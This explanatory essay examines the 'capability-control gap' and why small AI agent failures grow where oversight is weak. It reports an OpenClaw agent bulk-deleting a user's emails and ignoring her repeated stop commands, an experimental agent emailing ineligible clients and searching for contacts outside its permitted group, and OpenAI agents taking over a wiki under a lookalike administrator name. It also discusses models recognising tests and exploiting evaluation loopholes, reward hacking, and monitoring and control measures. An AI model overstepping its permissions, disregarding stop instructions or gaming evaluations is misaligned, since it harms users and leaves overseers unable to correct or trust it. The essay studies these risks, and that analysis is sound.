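# The Capability-Control Gap: How Small AI Failures Grow Where Oversight Is Weak

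## What the capability-control gap is

The capability-control gap is the difference between the consequential things a deployed AI system can do and the capacity of people, institutions and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, limit and interrupt it. The term comes from recent writing on AI risk. It combines two subjects that people often discuss separately, how capable a system is and how well anyone can check it, because neither alone determines how much harm the system might do. A bank could run a very capable system within tight limits for years without trouble, while a mediocre system with unrestricted access to someone's files could do damage in minutes.

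The gap matters most because of a further claim, that small failures grow large before anyone responds when capable AI runs under weak oversight. Only parts of that claim are plausible on their face, and several of its terms need defining before it can be assessed. Clearing out an email inbox, an ordinary chore, illustrates most of them.

### An agent in an inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue let an AI agent called OpenClaw work on her email. Yue directs alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, at Meta Superintelligence Labs. An agent is an AI model that takes actions over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a code runner or an email account. A chatbot can give bad advice about which messages to delete, but an agent can delete them itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, traces the added risk of agents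 to this independence, which makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts about what happened, along with a screenshot. Yue had told the agent to look through the inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until told to. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the same routine had worked on a small test inbox for weeks, and she had come to trust it. The real inbox was much bigger. A language model can take in only so much text at once, and when a session outgrows the limit, agent software condenses the earlier part, a step that engineers call compaction. Here the compaction dropped the instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting mail in bulk. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01 and to stop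 at 6:02 and 6:03, but it kept issuing delete commands. She could not halt the program from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

*Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, reports the loss of hundreds of emails. Yue called it a "rookie mistake", according to Ahmed's Fortune article *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (2026).

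An agent's permissions are the actions it can carry out without asking anyone. OpenClaw had permission to delete emails, and only a sentence in the chat kept it from doing so. The software treated that sentence like any other text, so it could remove it when compacting the chat. If the email service had refused deletions from the agent's account, compaction would have made no difference.

Oversight is harder to define. Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn that requirements for "human oversight" risk writing vague or inconsistent ideas into rules, and they cite regulatory texts that use the term, including the EU's AI Act. In this report, oversight means people watching a system, judging what it does and stepping in. Control capacity is the broader term for the combined ability of developers, users, institutions and technical safeguards to prevent or stop harmful AI behaviour. It includes safeguards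 such as permission settings, which work even when no one is watching the system.

Having a human reviewer does not guarantee effective oversight. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that approval becomes largely a formality unless the reviewer has usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the authority to step in, and a practical way to change what happens. Yue had the evidence, since the commands appeared in the chat as they ran, and nobody disputed her authority over her own mail, but from her phone she had no practical way to change what happened. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, uses the term "oversight failure" for this kind of breakdown, in which harm goes ahead although somebody is nominally responsible for catching it.

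Approving every action by hand is not a workable remedy either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* starts from the point that people cannot approve each step once agents run long chains of actions. It recommends human decisions at chosen points, with more of them where an action is risky or hard to reverse, and it allows developers to relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. Relaxing requirements this way is sensible, but Yue's case shows a weakness in it. Her agent had proved reliable on an inbox too small to trigger compaction, so its record was not good evidence of how it would handle a larger one.

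A loosely governed setting is a deployment with broad permissions, little monitoring, no clear person in charge or no tested way to stop it. Yue's deployment had broad permissions and no tested way to stop it, although someone was clearly in charge. Larger organisations may not have even a clear person in charge. Ahmed quotes Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, on "accountability laundering", her phrase for companies blaming the algorithm for a failure.

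### The gap as a subtraction

Sienicki and Sienicki published their paper in October 2026. Its subject is much grander than email (they ask how AI could contribute to human extinction or to a permanent loss of human control), but the definition they give works at any size:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

G(t) is the gap at time t, and C_AI(t) stands for the consequential capabilities of AI at that time. Early in the paper the Sienickis apply C_AI(t) to AI systems generally, and later to "a specified deployment". The later version is more useful, because what a system can bring about depends on much more than the model inside it. The same model can run in an isolated test environment or have the passwords to a payments system. The Sienickis therefore treat the whole configuration as the thing to assess, including the tools, memory, credentials and the software that turns a proposed action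 into a real one. Improving a model does not in itself widen its permissions, but connecting it to a new tool makes it more consequential even if the model is unchanged.

C_control(t) stands for how well developers, governments and other institutions, together with technical safeguards, can test, monitor, restrict and stop the AI system. The Sienickis call this capacity "preventive" and account separately for preservation and recovery after a catastrophe, though they grant that the same institutions may serve both purposes. Applied to Yue's inbox, this division would put a backup of her mail outside C_control, because the backup would reduce the loss but not stop the deletion.

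Control can change a great deal while capability stays the same. An experiment by Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, comes close to isolating this. He simulated a Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff, no security function and a compliance consultant who comes in two days a month. An agent had to email quarterly updates to existing clients who counted as professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. In the data for the main comparison, 14 of the 415 invented contacts met all three conditions. A simulated manager then sent six increasingly impatient messages asking for a bigger number, none of which lifted a restriction. In one version, the agent's configuration stated the three conditions in a sentence. In the other, it said only that the agent helps with client communications and quarterly reporting. Voroshilov thinks small firms tend to deploy agents this second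 way, with rules that the compliance officer knows but hasn't written down.

When the conditions were not stated, the agent emailed ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs, reaching 220 people in the worst run. It did so in 4 of 15 runs when the conditions were stated. The paper's abstract gives 2 of 15, but that matches the count for a milder version with three messages, so 4 against 13 is the fairer comparison. The model, data, pressure and legal duties were identical, so a line of configuration can account for much of the gap. The test used one invented firm and mostly one model, deepseek-chat, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

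A second finding casts doubt on the safety of the stated version. In all fifteen of those runs, the agent at some point searched for contacts outside the permitted group, though it usually went no further. Someone checking only the sent mail would have seen a mostly well-behaved system and missed how often it had gathered what it needed to break the law.

### Why nobody can yet put a number on it

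Capability and control have no common unit, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. The Sienickis acknowledge this and call G(t) "conceptual shorthand". For G(t) to be more than shorthand, an assessor would have to express capability as the demands it places on particular safeguards, and then measure the safeguards against those demands. Scoring capability and control from 0 to 1 does not make the two comparable, because the scores are still unrelated.

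The choice of unit can even reverse the trend. Suppose an assessor scores capability at 10 in January and 20 in June, and control at 10 and then 15. The gap has grown from 0 to 5. A second assessor of the same deployment measures control in units a third the size, so the same safeguards score 30 and then 45. The gap has now narrowed, from −20 to −25. Until someone justifies a common scale, the claim that the gap is widening is an impression, though it may be correct.

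A single score also hides weaknesses in particular areas. Yue's arrangement would have scored well on visibility, because she could read the commands as they ran, but badly on interruption. The average might have looked tolerable, even though the agent would still have deleted her mail. The Sienickis therefore expect a practical assessment to keep separate requirements for separate kinds of failure. For an email agent, these might be that it cannot delete without approval, that its standing instructions survive compaction, and that the owner can halt it from any device. An engineer could test each of them in an afternoon without computing G.

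### When a gap is too large

If someone did find a defensible scale, the gap would widen whenever capability grew faster than control, that is, whenever dC_AI/dt > dC_control/dt. For a deployment that changes in jumps, with a new model one month and a new tool the next, the change in the gap would be ΔG = ΔC_AI − ΔC_control. Both formulas follow from the definition of the gap, so they are not evidence that capability is actually growing faster than control.

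The arithmetic also doesn't show whether a system is safe. A widening gap can be safe if the safeguards were more than sufficient to begin with. For example, an agent might book meeting rooms under a cap of ten bookings a day, all of which a receptionist can cancel. If an upgrade lets it book rooms in a second building, the gap widens because the agent can do more under the same controls, but the cap and the receptionist still cover anything that could go wrong. A constant gap can also be unsafe. An agent with unlimited power to delete and no working stop is inadequately controlled from the first day, and remains so if nothing changes.

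This requires a threshold between adequate and inadequate controls, and the Sienickis propose a hypothetical one, G_crit. For a specified kind of behaviour, a set of controls fails its requirement when G(t) ≥ G_crit. If G_crit were 5, for example, the controls would still meet the requirement as the gap widened from 1 to 3. They would fail all year if the gap stayed at 6, and they would still fail if it narrowed from 9 to 7, despite the improvement.

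The boundary G_crit allows a limited guarantee. A gap that starts below G_crit will stay below it if the boundary does not move and the gap never grows. Most of the difficulty is in establishing these conditions. The Sienickis give no value for G_crit, and they doubt that one number would work in every domain. Some domains may need several criteria, and reliability may decline gradually, without a sharp threshold. Crossing G_crit would show that control is deficient, not that a catastrophe will follow. A change of context, or a kind of failure that nobody assessed, can invalidate the whole assessment.

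Yue's inbox is a small example of this. The real inbox was larger than the test one and triggered compaction, which removed the instruction to wait, so control capacity dropped within a session. This happened without the agent becoming more capable or gaining broader permission to delete, whereas accounts of the gap tend to describe capability growing faster than control.

### Whether the gap is structural

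The other work that defines the capability-control gap, *Artificial Intelligence and the Control Deficit* (2026), does so more boldly, as a "widening mismatch". The preprint, from the Billypod Education Foundation, appeared on the repository Zenodo in April. On this account the gap is structural and will not pass, because capability and control grow in different ways. Capability grows as developers add computation and data, following regularities that researchers call scaling laws. Control grows slowly because it depends on understanding: on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), on people specifying what they want, and on institutions adapting.

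If "widening" is part of the definition, a gap that narrowed would no longer count as one. The Sienickis' definition leaves the direction open, which makes it better for finding out whether the gap is widening. The preprint's argument about scaling is still worth considering, because some control does depend on understanding. For example, buying more chips would not obviously fix the "evaluation gap" described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which performance on tests before release does not reliably predict risk in use. The report also notes that it has become more common for models to tell tests apart from real deployment.

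But many controls do not require understanding the model. Operators can block a model's access to contacts who never gave consent without knowing why it tries to widen a mailing list. Voroshilov tested a restriction of that kind along with three other controls that need no security engineer, and together they ended unlawful contact in every run. Such controls are software, so they can be copied as easily as the agents. The Singapore document also lists AI-assisted oversight as a form of human oversight. That form could grow with computing power, though it is unclear how far it should be trusted. The preprint's argument is strongest for judging what a new system might do and weak for limiting what it is allowed to do. Whether the gap is structural therefore depends on how much of the necessary control simple limits can provide.

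The exact phrase "capability-control gap" is rare. These two works, both from 2026, appear to be the only ones that define it, and their definitions differ on whether the gap must be widening. The underlying ideas are much older.

### Older ideas behind the term

The Sienickis relate the capability-control gap to the control problem that the computer scientist Stuart Russell discussed in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which is how people could keep power over machines more intelligent than themselves. Campanella (2024), in *Which AI Risks Matter?*, retells the related "gorilla problem", in which the ancestors of gorillas gave rise by chance to the human line and the two species then took radically different paths. The capability-control gap does not require a system that surpasses human beings, because a limited one is enough to make control inadequate if people run it at sufficient scale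 or connect it to decisions that matter.

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy in Britain, described a dilemma of timing in 1980. Early on, when people can still steer a technology, they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* restates this as a tension between the conditions for knowledge and the conditions for control. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply the dilemma to AI and add that industry practice becomes the baseline where no mature safety standard exists. The clearest AI example of how hard late control can be is the open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The *International AI Safety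 Report 2026* points out that developers cannot recall such a model once it is released.

Collingridge was less fatalistic than the dilemma suggests. Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work, which is largely about ways around it. These include keeping options open, making a technology's performance less sensitive to error, and preferring decisions that people can later correct. A test inbox and a tested off switch are both precautions of this kind.

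The most important idea for understanding small failures comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who sorted hazardous systems along two dimensions in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. Interactions between parts can be linear, where one event visibly leads to the next, or complex, where parts affect each other in unplanned ways. Coupling can be loose, with slack and time between steps, or tight, so that a disturbance spreads before anyone can contain it. Perrow expected serious accidents as a matter of course in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, often from trivial beginnings. He also expected extra safeguards to make some of these accidents worse by adding complexity. Barkett and colleagues retell the standard example, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, in which a relief valve stuck open, the indicators contradicted one another, and the operators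 acted on a mistaken understanding of the reactor's condition.

The inbox deletion follows the same pattern on a small scale. Compaction shortened the text and the delete command removed the emails, each as designed. Together they caused harm so quickly that Yue had only a few minutes to react. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) applies Perrow's theory to much larger AI disasters that grow out of interacting minor failures.

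Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticize both Perrow's theory and its main rival for using ambiguous concepts and confusing reliability with safety. The second criticism applies directly to agents, since OpenClaw did harm by carrying out its delete commands quite reliably. Perrow held that such accidents are inevitable, but the claim about small AI failures requires only that they are likely under loose governance and become much rarer when somebody tightens the permissions or adds slack.

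### The claim in four premises

The claim that small failures grow large under weak oversight rests on four premises:

1. Oversight responds more slowly than deployed systems change.
2. People and organisations deploy capable systems before the controls for them are ready.
3. Failures in these systems multiply through processes that researchers can identify.
4. Existing barriers do not stop the multiplying failures in time.

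All four premises have to hold, at least in the settings the claim is about. The first concerns response time, which is the time from a change or failure in a deployed system to an adequate response by the people responsible. The Sienickis write the lag as an inequality in which the interval between consequential changes is shorter than the response time. They caution that this proves little by itself, because existing restrictions may already cover a change, or the deployer may hold it back until a response is ready. The argument also needs the second premise because slow oversight does no harm if the system isn't switched on.

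The third premise is about how small failures become large ones. Yue's inbox does not illustrate this, because the failure emptied part of one mailbox and did not spread. One way a failure can multiply is correlated failure, in which the same failure occurs in many places at once because they share a model, data or infrastructure. Another is an error cascade, in which one mistake spreads through agents or systems that each accept it from another. Cascades are a particular worry in multi-agent systems, where several agents read and use one another's output. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) identifies the danger there as "strong coupling", in which agents rely on each other even when the others' actions do harm. False claims can spread this way and then reach people. A third is self-reinforcing behaviour, whose results make the same behaviour more likely or more common. A familiar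 starting point is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. If training rewards this behaviour, the system will tend to repeat it. Each of these routes needs separate evidence. For example, a thousand copies of an agent failing on the same morning does not prove a cascade, because they could all fail without passing anything to one another.

The fourth premise is a comparison of speeds, and it is the easiest of the four to make false on purpose. Suppose a failure begins with one case and doubles every hour. If the people responsible take eight hours to respond, they find 256 cases. An automatic stop rule is a preset limit that halts or slows a system without waiting for a human decision. A rule set at ten cases would cut the failure off during the fourth hour, however long people took to respond, provided that the rule counted the right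 thing and the system could not get around it.

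## Why oversight falls behind capability

The first of the four premises is that oversight responds more slowly than deployed systems change. Sienicki and Sienicki write it as a comparison of two lengths of time:

τ_capability < τ_response

The term on the left is the typical interval between consequential changes to a deployed system, such as a new model, a new tool or wider permissions. The term on the right is the response time, which includes the time to assess the change. Suppose a shop updates its customer-service agent every four weeks, and its reviewers need six weeks to assess an update. If they take the updates in turn, they finish eight assessments in 48 weeks while twelve updates arrive. If they skip to the newest version each time, they avoid the backlog, but the shop has already replaced each version by the time they finish assessing it.

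The shop may be safe even if the inequality holds for years. If the payment system blocks any refund above $20, most updates make little difference to how much money the agent can lose, and the shop can hold back any update it considers risky. Harm can also occur when the inequality doesn't hold, because it doesn't account for the speed of the failure itself. The owners of a payroll system might change it once in two years and need only a week to assess the change, but if the change lets an agent send money to any account, the money could be gone within an hour.

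It is more useful as a guide to where to look. The Sienickis think lag becomes worrying when people repeatedly put consequential changes into use before anyone can assess or limit the effects. They think only a study of the actual development process can show whether this happens. Much of the current evidence concerns one company, Anthropic, which publishes long risk reports and lets outsiders review them. Other developers may be quicker or slower.

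### What tests before release miss

The Sienickis describe the evaluation gap with two sets. K_relevant holds the behaviours and capabilities that matter where the system will run, and K_assessed holds those that evaluators have adequately characterised. What remains is

K_uncharacterized = K_relevant \ K_assessed

where the backslash means "without". For Yue's agent, working through an inbox big enough to trigger compaction belonged to the first set but not the second. Nobody can list the remainder in advance, because nobody fully knows K_relevant. A large remainder is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't prove that something dangerous is in there.

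What a model can do also differs from what it tends to do, a distinction the Sienickis take from Shevlane and colleagues (2023). A test may show that a model can break into a network without showing whether it would try to during ordinary work. Tendencies have become harder to test as more models distinguish tests from real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models now more often exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards. Adding safeguards is a sensible response to an inconclusive test, but it only works for dangers the developer already suspects.

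Tests also become less useful once models score close to the maximum, because they no longer separate a stronger model from a weaker one. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), this had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research, and the company kept its "low" rating for that risk with less confidence than before.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a different part of the same report in October. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, misalignment in its models (behaviour that departs from what their developers intend) posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards or the alignment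 training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

Their reassurance depends mostly on C_AI being small and little on C_control being large, so it weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic concedes some of this. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations that Anthropic's models may have stronger covert capabilities or recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that capabilities may change suddenly with scale. The review was also limited, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

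The dates give a rough measure of response time. Anthropic's report covered models up to July 15. METR's review of the misalignment section came out 97 days later, on October 20, and by then Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Opus 5. A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), took 113 days. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is much less useful if outsiders learn sixteen weeks later that a model may have passed it. METR had been harsher about Anthropic's previous case. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that the company had not adequately supported its February conclusion that this risk was very low.

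Some of the best evidence about a model's risks arrives only after its release. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR based part of its confidence in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 on weeks of public use without a major incident. Public use samples K_relevant directly, which no laboratory test can do, but it also makes the public participants in the test.

### Reading time

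People can still check a system's output when there are no tests left to run. Yue had the evidence and the authority but no means of changing the outcome. Engineers who review AI-written code usually have all three, but they may not have time to read the code.

In the third quarter of 2026, each Anthropic engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to a company securities filing cited by Infobae in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). If colleagues spent the same number of hours reading each engineer's code as in 2024, each line would get about 2.2 percent (1/45) of the reading time a line got then.

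If, for illustration, a reviewer had one hour a day to check 100 lines in 2024, each line got 36 seconds. The same hour must now cover 4,500 lines at 0.8 seconds each, which is too fast to read. Restoring the old pace would take 45 hours a day. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review instead of writing line by line, so daily review time has probably grown, but even eight uninterrupted hours would allow only 6.4 seconds per line. The filing measures only volume, and a throwaway script needs less scrutiny than a change to the login system, so reviewers who choose well what to check closely lose less than the arithmetic suggests.

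Automated review software can read every line. If it passes one line in 45 to a person, the person is back to reviewing 100 lines at 36 seconds each, but never sees the lines the software doesn't flag. Suppose two lines in every thousand are dangerous. In 2024 an engineer's output contained 0.2 such lines a day, and a human reviewer who missed a tenth of them let one through every fifty days. At 4,500 lines a day, there are nine. An automated reviewer that also misses a tenth lets 0.9 through each day, even if people catch everything it flags. To get back to one every fifty days, it would have to miss no more than about 0.2 percent. Safer code would also help, and AI-written code may well be safer, but the number of lines doesn't measure safety. If one model writes the code and a closely related model reviews it, the reviewer may also overlook the same kinds of errors as the writer.

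The effect of an automated check depends on when it runs. Anthropic's report separates asynchronous monitoring, which examines what agents have already done, from blocking interventions such as sandboxes (isolated environments), reviews of code changes and classifiers that can stop an action. Asynchronous monitoring shortens the response time. A block that works makes the response time irrelevant for the actions it covers, which is why the shop with the $20 cap could manage with slow reviewers. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its asynchronous monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

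### Noticing, telling and stopping

An organisation's response time includes how long it takes to notice a failure, tell whoever can act, reach a decision and carry it out. A fast repair is little help if noticing takes most of a year, as it once did at Anthropic. According to ai.rud.is, the company disclosed in August that a gap in its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and the disclosure retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz highlights another disclosure from the same document, that in one instance agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. These are routine operational failures that a company could have at any level of AI capability, but they do more damage when its agents are more capable.

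Disclosing an AI failure can take as long as noticing it. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for working on tasks. From May 26, some of them edited under a name that looked like an administrator's but had a Cyrillic letter in place of the identical-looking Latin one. The public learned of this around the start of September, although OpenAI had apparently known for many months. Moody dislikes the word "rogue" for such cases because it treats software as a person and obscures the important questions, one of which is surely why the disclosure took so long. Anthropic's risk report has a shorter built-in delay. It appeared a month after the last events it covered, and Mowshowitz considers even that long at the current pace.

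Outsiders may also learn a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive internal data and could publish their main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The reason is understandable, but readers still largely have to trust someone who has seen the data.

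Oversight also depends on who may stop the system. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the comparison fails because METR is too small, is too close to the company socially, and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. Anthropic partly addressed such criticism the next month. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, it gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, along with company hardware and desks, and cannot veto the risk analyses they publish. This should shorten the time it takes to notice and report problems, but it gives METR no power to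 stop anything, so Gyges's objection about authority stands.

Anthropic has loosened its commitment to slow down or halt when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the third version of the company's safety policy drops its unilateral promises to do so. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the exchange and summarises Amodei's defence that the company needed the flexibility.

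### Legislatures

Lawmakers move even more slowly, partly because they face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Early rules may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed to harm. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most risk management remains voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions have begun to make parts of it a legal requirement.

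How far oversight falls behind during a delay depends heavily on how fast capability grows. According to gentic.news, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber capability was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Over a two-year legislative process, capability would grow eightfold at the first rate and roughly 34-fold at the second. The exact multiples are unreliable because they assume steady growth. The calculation is mainly a reason to avoid writing particular capability levels into statutes, since they would go out of date in a way that a duty to maintain a working means of stopping the system would not.

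### How fast capability moved in 2026

The AI Security Institute's own tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into, give the clearest picture of capability. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated small and weakly defended company, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the first version of the model completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6 of 10. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, an industrial control range that no earlier model had passed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

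*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) describes the harder range the institute built next, Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure and has no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

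When a model goes from failing every attempt at an attack to succeeding every time, its underlying ability may have changed less abruptly than the results suggest. If an attack has 32 steps and a model manages each with probability p, it completes the whole attack with probability p³². At p = 0.90 that is about 3 percent, and at p = 0.98 about 52 percent. Real attacks allow retries and detours, so this is only a rough model, but it shows how a modest gain at each step can produce a large one overall. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from a different set of tests that fit this reading. The success rate on hard challenges rose from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 percent for GPT-6 Astra, and neither model solved any in the top tier.

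Zero Energy is also limited as evidence about the world outside the laboratory. The simulation had no security team watching, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. The result measures capability but leaves out most of control, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly warns against concluding that anyone with the public version could break into a real company.

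For general work, METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that in March 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95 percent interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval is wide because METR was running out of tasks long enough to challenge the model. A month earlier, Bengio and colleagues had written that coding agents could reliably complete some tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. The two figures are compatible because reliable completion is a much stricter standard than success half the time, and the stricter standard matters more to an organisation deciding what to leave unsupervised.

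METR's November assessment suggests that capability progress has sped up. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported the finding alongside Amodei's public calls to slow down.

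The institute needed five months to build a range that two models beat the first time it tested them, so the inequality held for tests of hacking ability in 2026. More encouragingly, the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, before OpenAI released it, which was early enough to give warning. OpenAI gave the model its "Critical" cyber rating at launch.

### The case that adoption is slow and control feasible

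Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, have made the best-known argument that such figures mislead. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish three stages, in which researchers invent AI methods, companies build products with them, and people and institutions slowly change how they work. Methods can improve within months, but their effects on the world depend on the later stages, which have their own limits on how fast they can move.

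They compare the spread of AI to that of electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they had rearranged whole plants around the motors, which took decades. In safety-critical work, they expect AI to spread at least as slowly, because mistakes can do serious harm and people insist on evidence. One example is a tool for predicting sepsis in hospital patients, which looked good in its developer's assessment but missed two thirds of cases in an outside study. They also warn against measuring adoption by counting users. In August 2024, about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but so lightly that it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. They don't trust benchmarks to predict usefulness either, because answering bar exam questions, for example, is different from a lawyer's daily work.

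Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning what people let it affect. Society can limit power without knowing how to limit capability, through audits, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers and giving software only the access it needs. Many of these methods are familiar from other engineering fields. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of directing and checking AI. They also expect companies to want control because a system that misreads instructions is bad for business and would be unlikely to be given more power.

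Slow adoption affects the inequality because τ_capability measures the interval between changes to *deployed* systems. If a hospital takes five years to adopt a new model, laboratories can release ten in the meantime without shortening the hospital's interval. On this view, the lag largely corrects itself, because the institutional slowness that lengthens τ_response also lengthens τ_capability.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) also supports the sceptics. It graded 19 studies of eight properties that might let an AI system escape human control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three reviewers independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property, and had findings that would apply to real deployments. The review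 concluded overall that loss of control is "weakly plausible". No study was strong enough to support a firmer judgement that any of the properties is present, and none scored high on applying to real deployments. The verdict was this weak even though the reviewers suspect their selection favoured striking positive results.

The reviewers judged it "weakly implausible" that the models they covered have situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. The strongest study also pointed against it. This fits poorly with the safety report by Bengio and colleagues, which says that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. However, the reviewers call situational awareness the property most sensitive to how the studies are scored, and generous scoring could reverse their finding. For the models they covered, at least, the question is less settled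 than the safety report suggests.

### What the sceptical case leaves out

The review covers experiments on systems available up to mid-2025, so it includes none of the 2026 incidents involving Yue's inbox, the wiki, or OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It is also limited to systems that seek power and resist correction. Uuk and colleagues exclude systems that are merely unpredictable, as well as passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions until effective oversight becomes impractical. Yue's agent would be excluded on both counts, because it ran after the cutoff and lost an instruction without seeking power. The claim about small failures doesn't depend on power-seeking, so weak evidence for power-seeking does little to undermine it.

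The reviewers use "weakly plausible" to describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. They doubt that responsible researchers could ever run a fully realistic test for the most dangerous properties. They also expect assessments like theirs to lag behind the newest systems. Their own review, published in October 2026, covers models from mid-2025 and is therefore more than a year behind.

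Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is harder to answer. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems and describe adoption as faster than that of the personal computer, but Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the significance of this kind of count. A better reply is that the delays they describe are missing inside AI companies, which use their own models as soon as they trust them, with no hospital board or regulator in between. The 45-fold rise in code per engineer shows how extensive that use already is. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of research speed rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would hold AI research back, though he thinks such a bottleneck could still appear later. His point concerns research inside laboratories and gives no reason to expect faster adoption in hospitals.

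Attackers don't have to reorganise institutions either. An intruder can use AI against a company that has never adopted it, and the quickest success against Zero Energy cost about $50. Narayanan and Kapoor would stress that defenders can use the same models to find their weaknesses first, but each organisation then has to make its own repairs, which takes time.

Small deployments are the most awkward cases for the sceptics. An average adoption rate includes both careful and careless users, but the claim under examination is about the careless ones. A hospital may spend years on approval, while someone with a laptop and an email password can set up an agent in an evening. Narayanan and Kapoor are persuasive about how much control a careful operator can have. But even Yue, who works on alignment, had neither a block on deletions nor a way to stop the agent from her phone.

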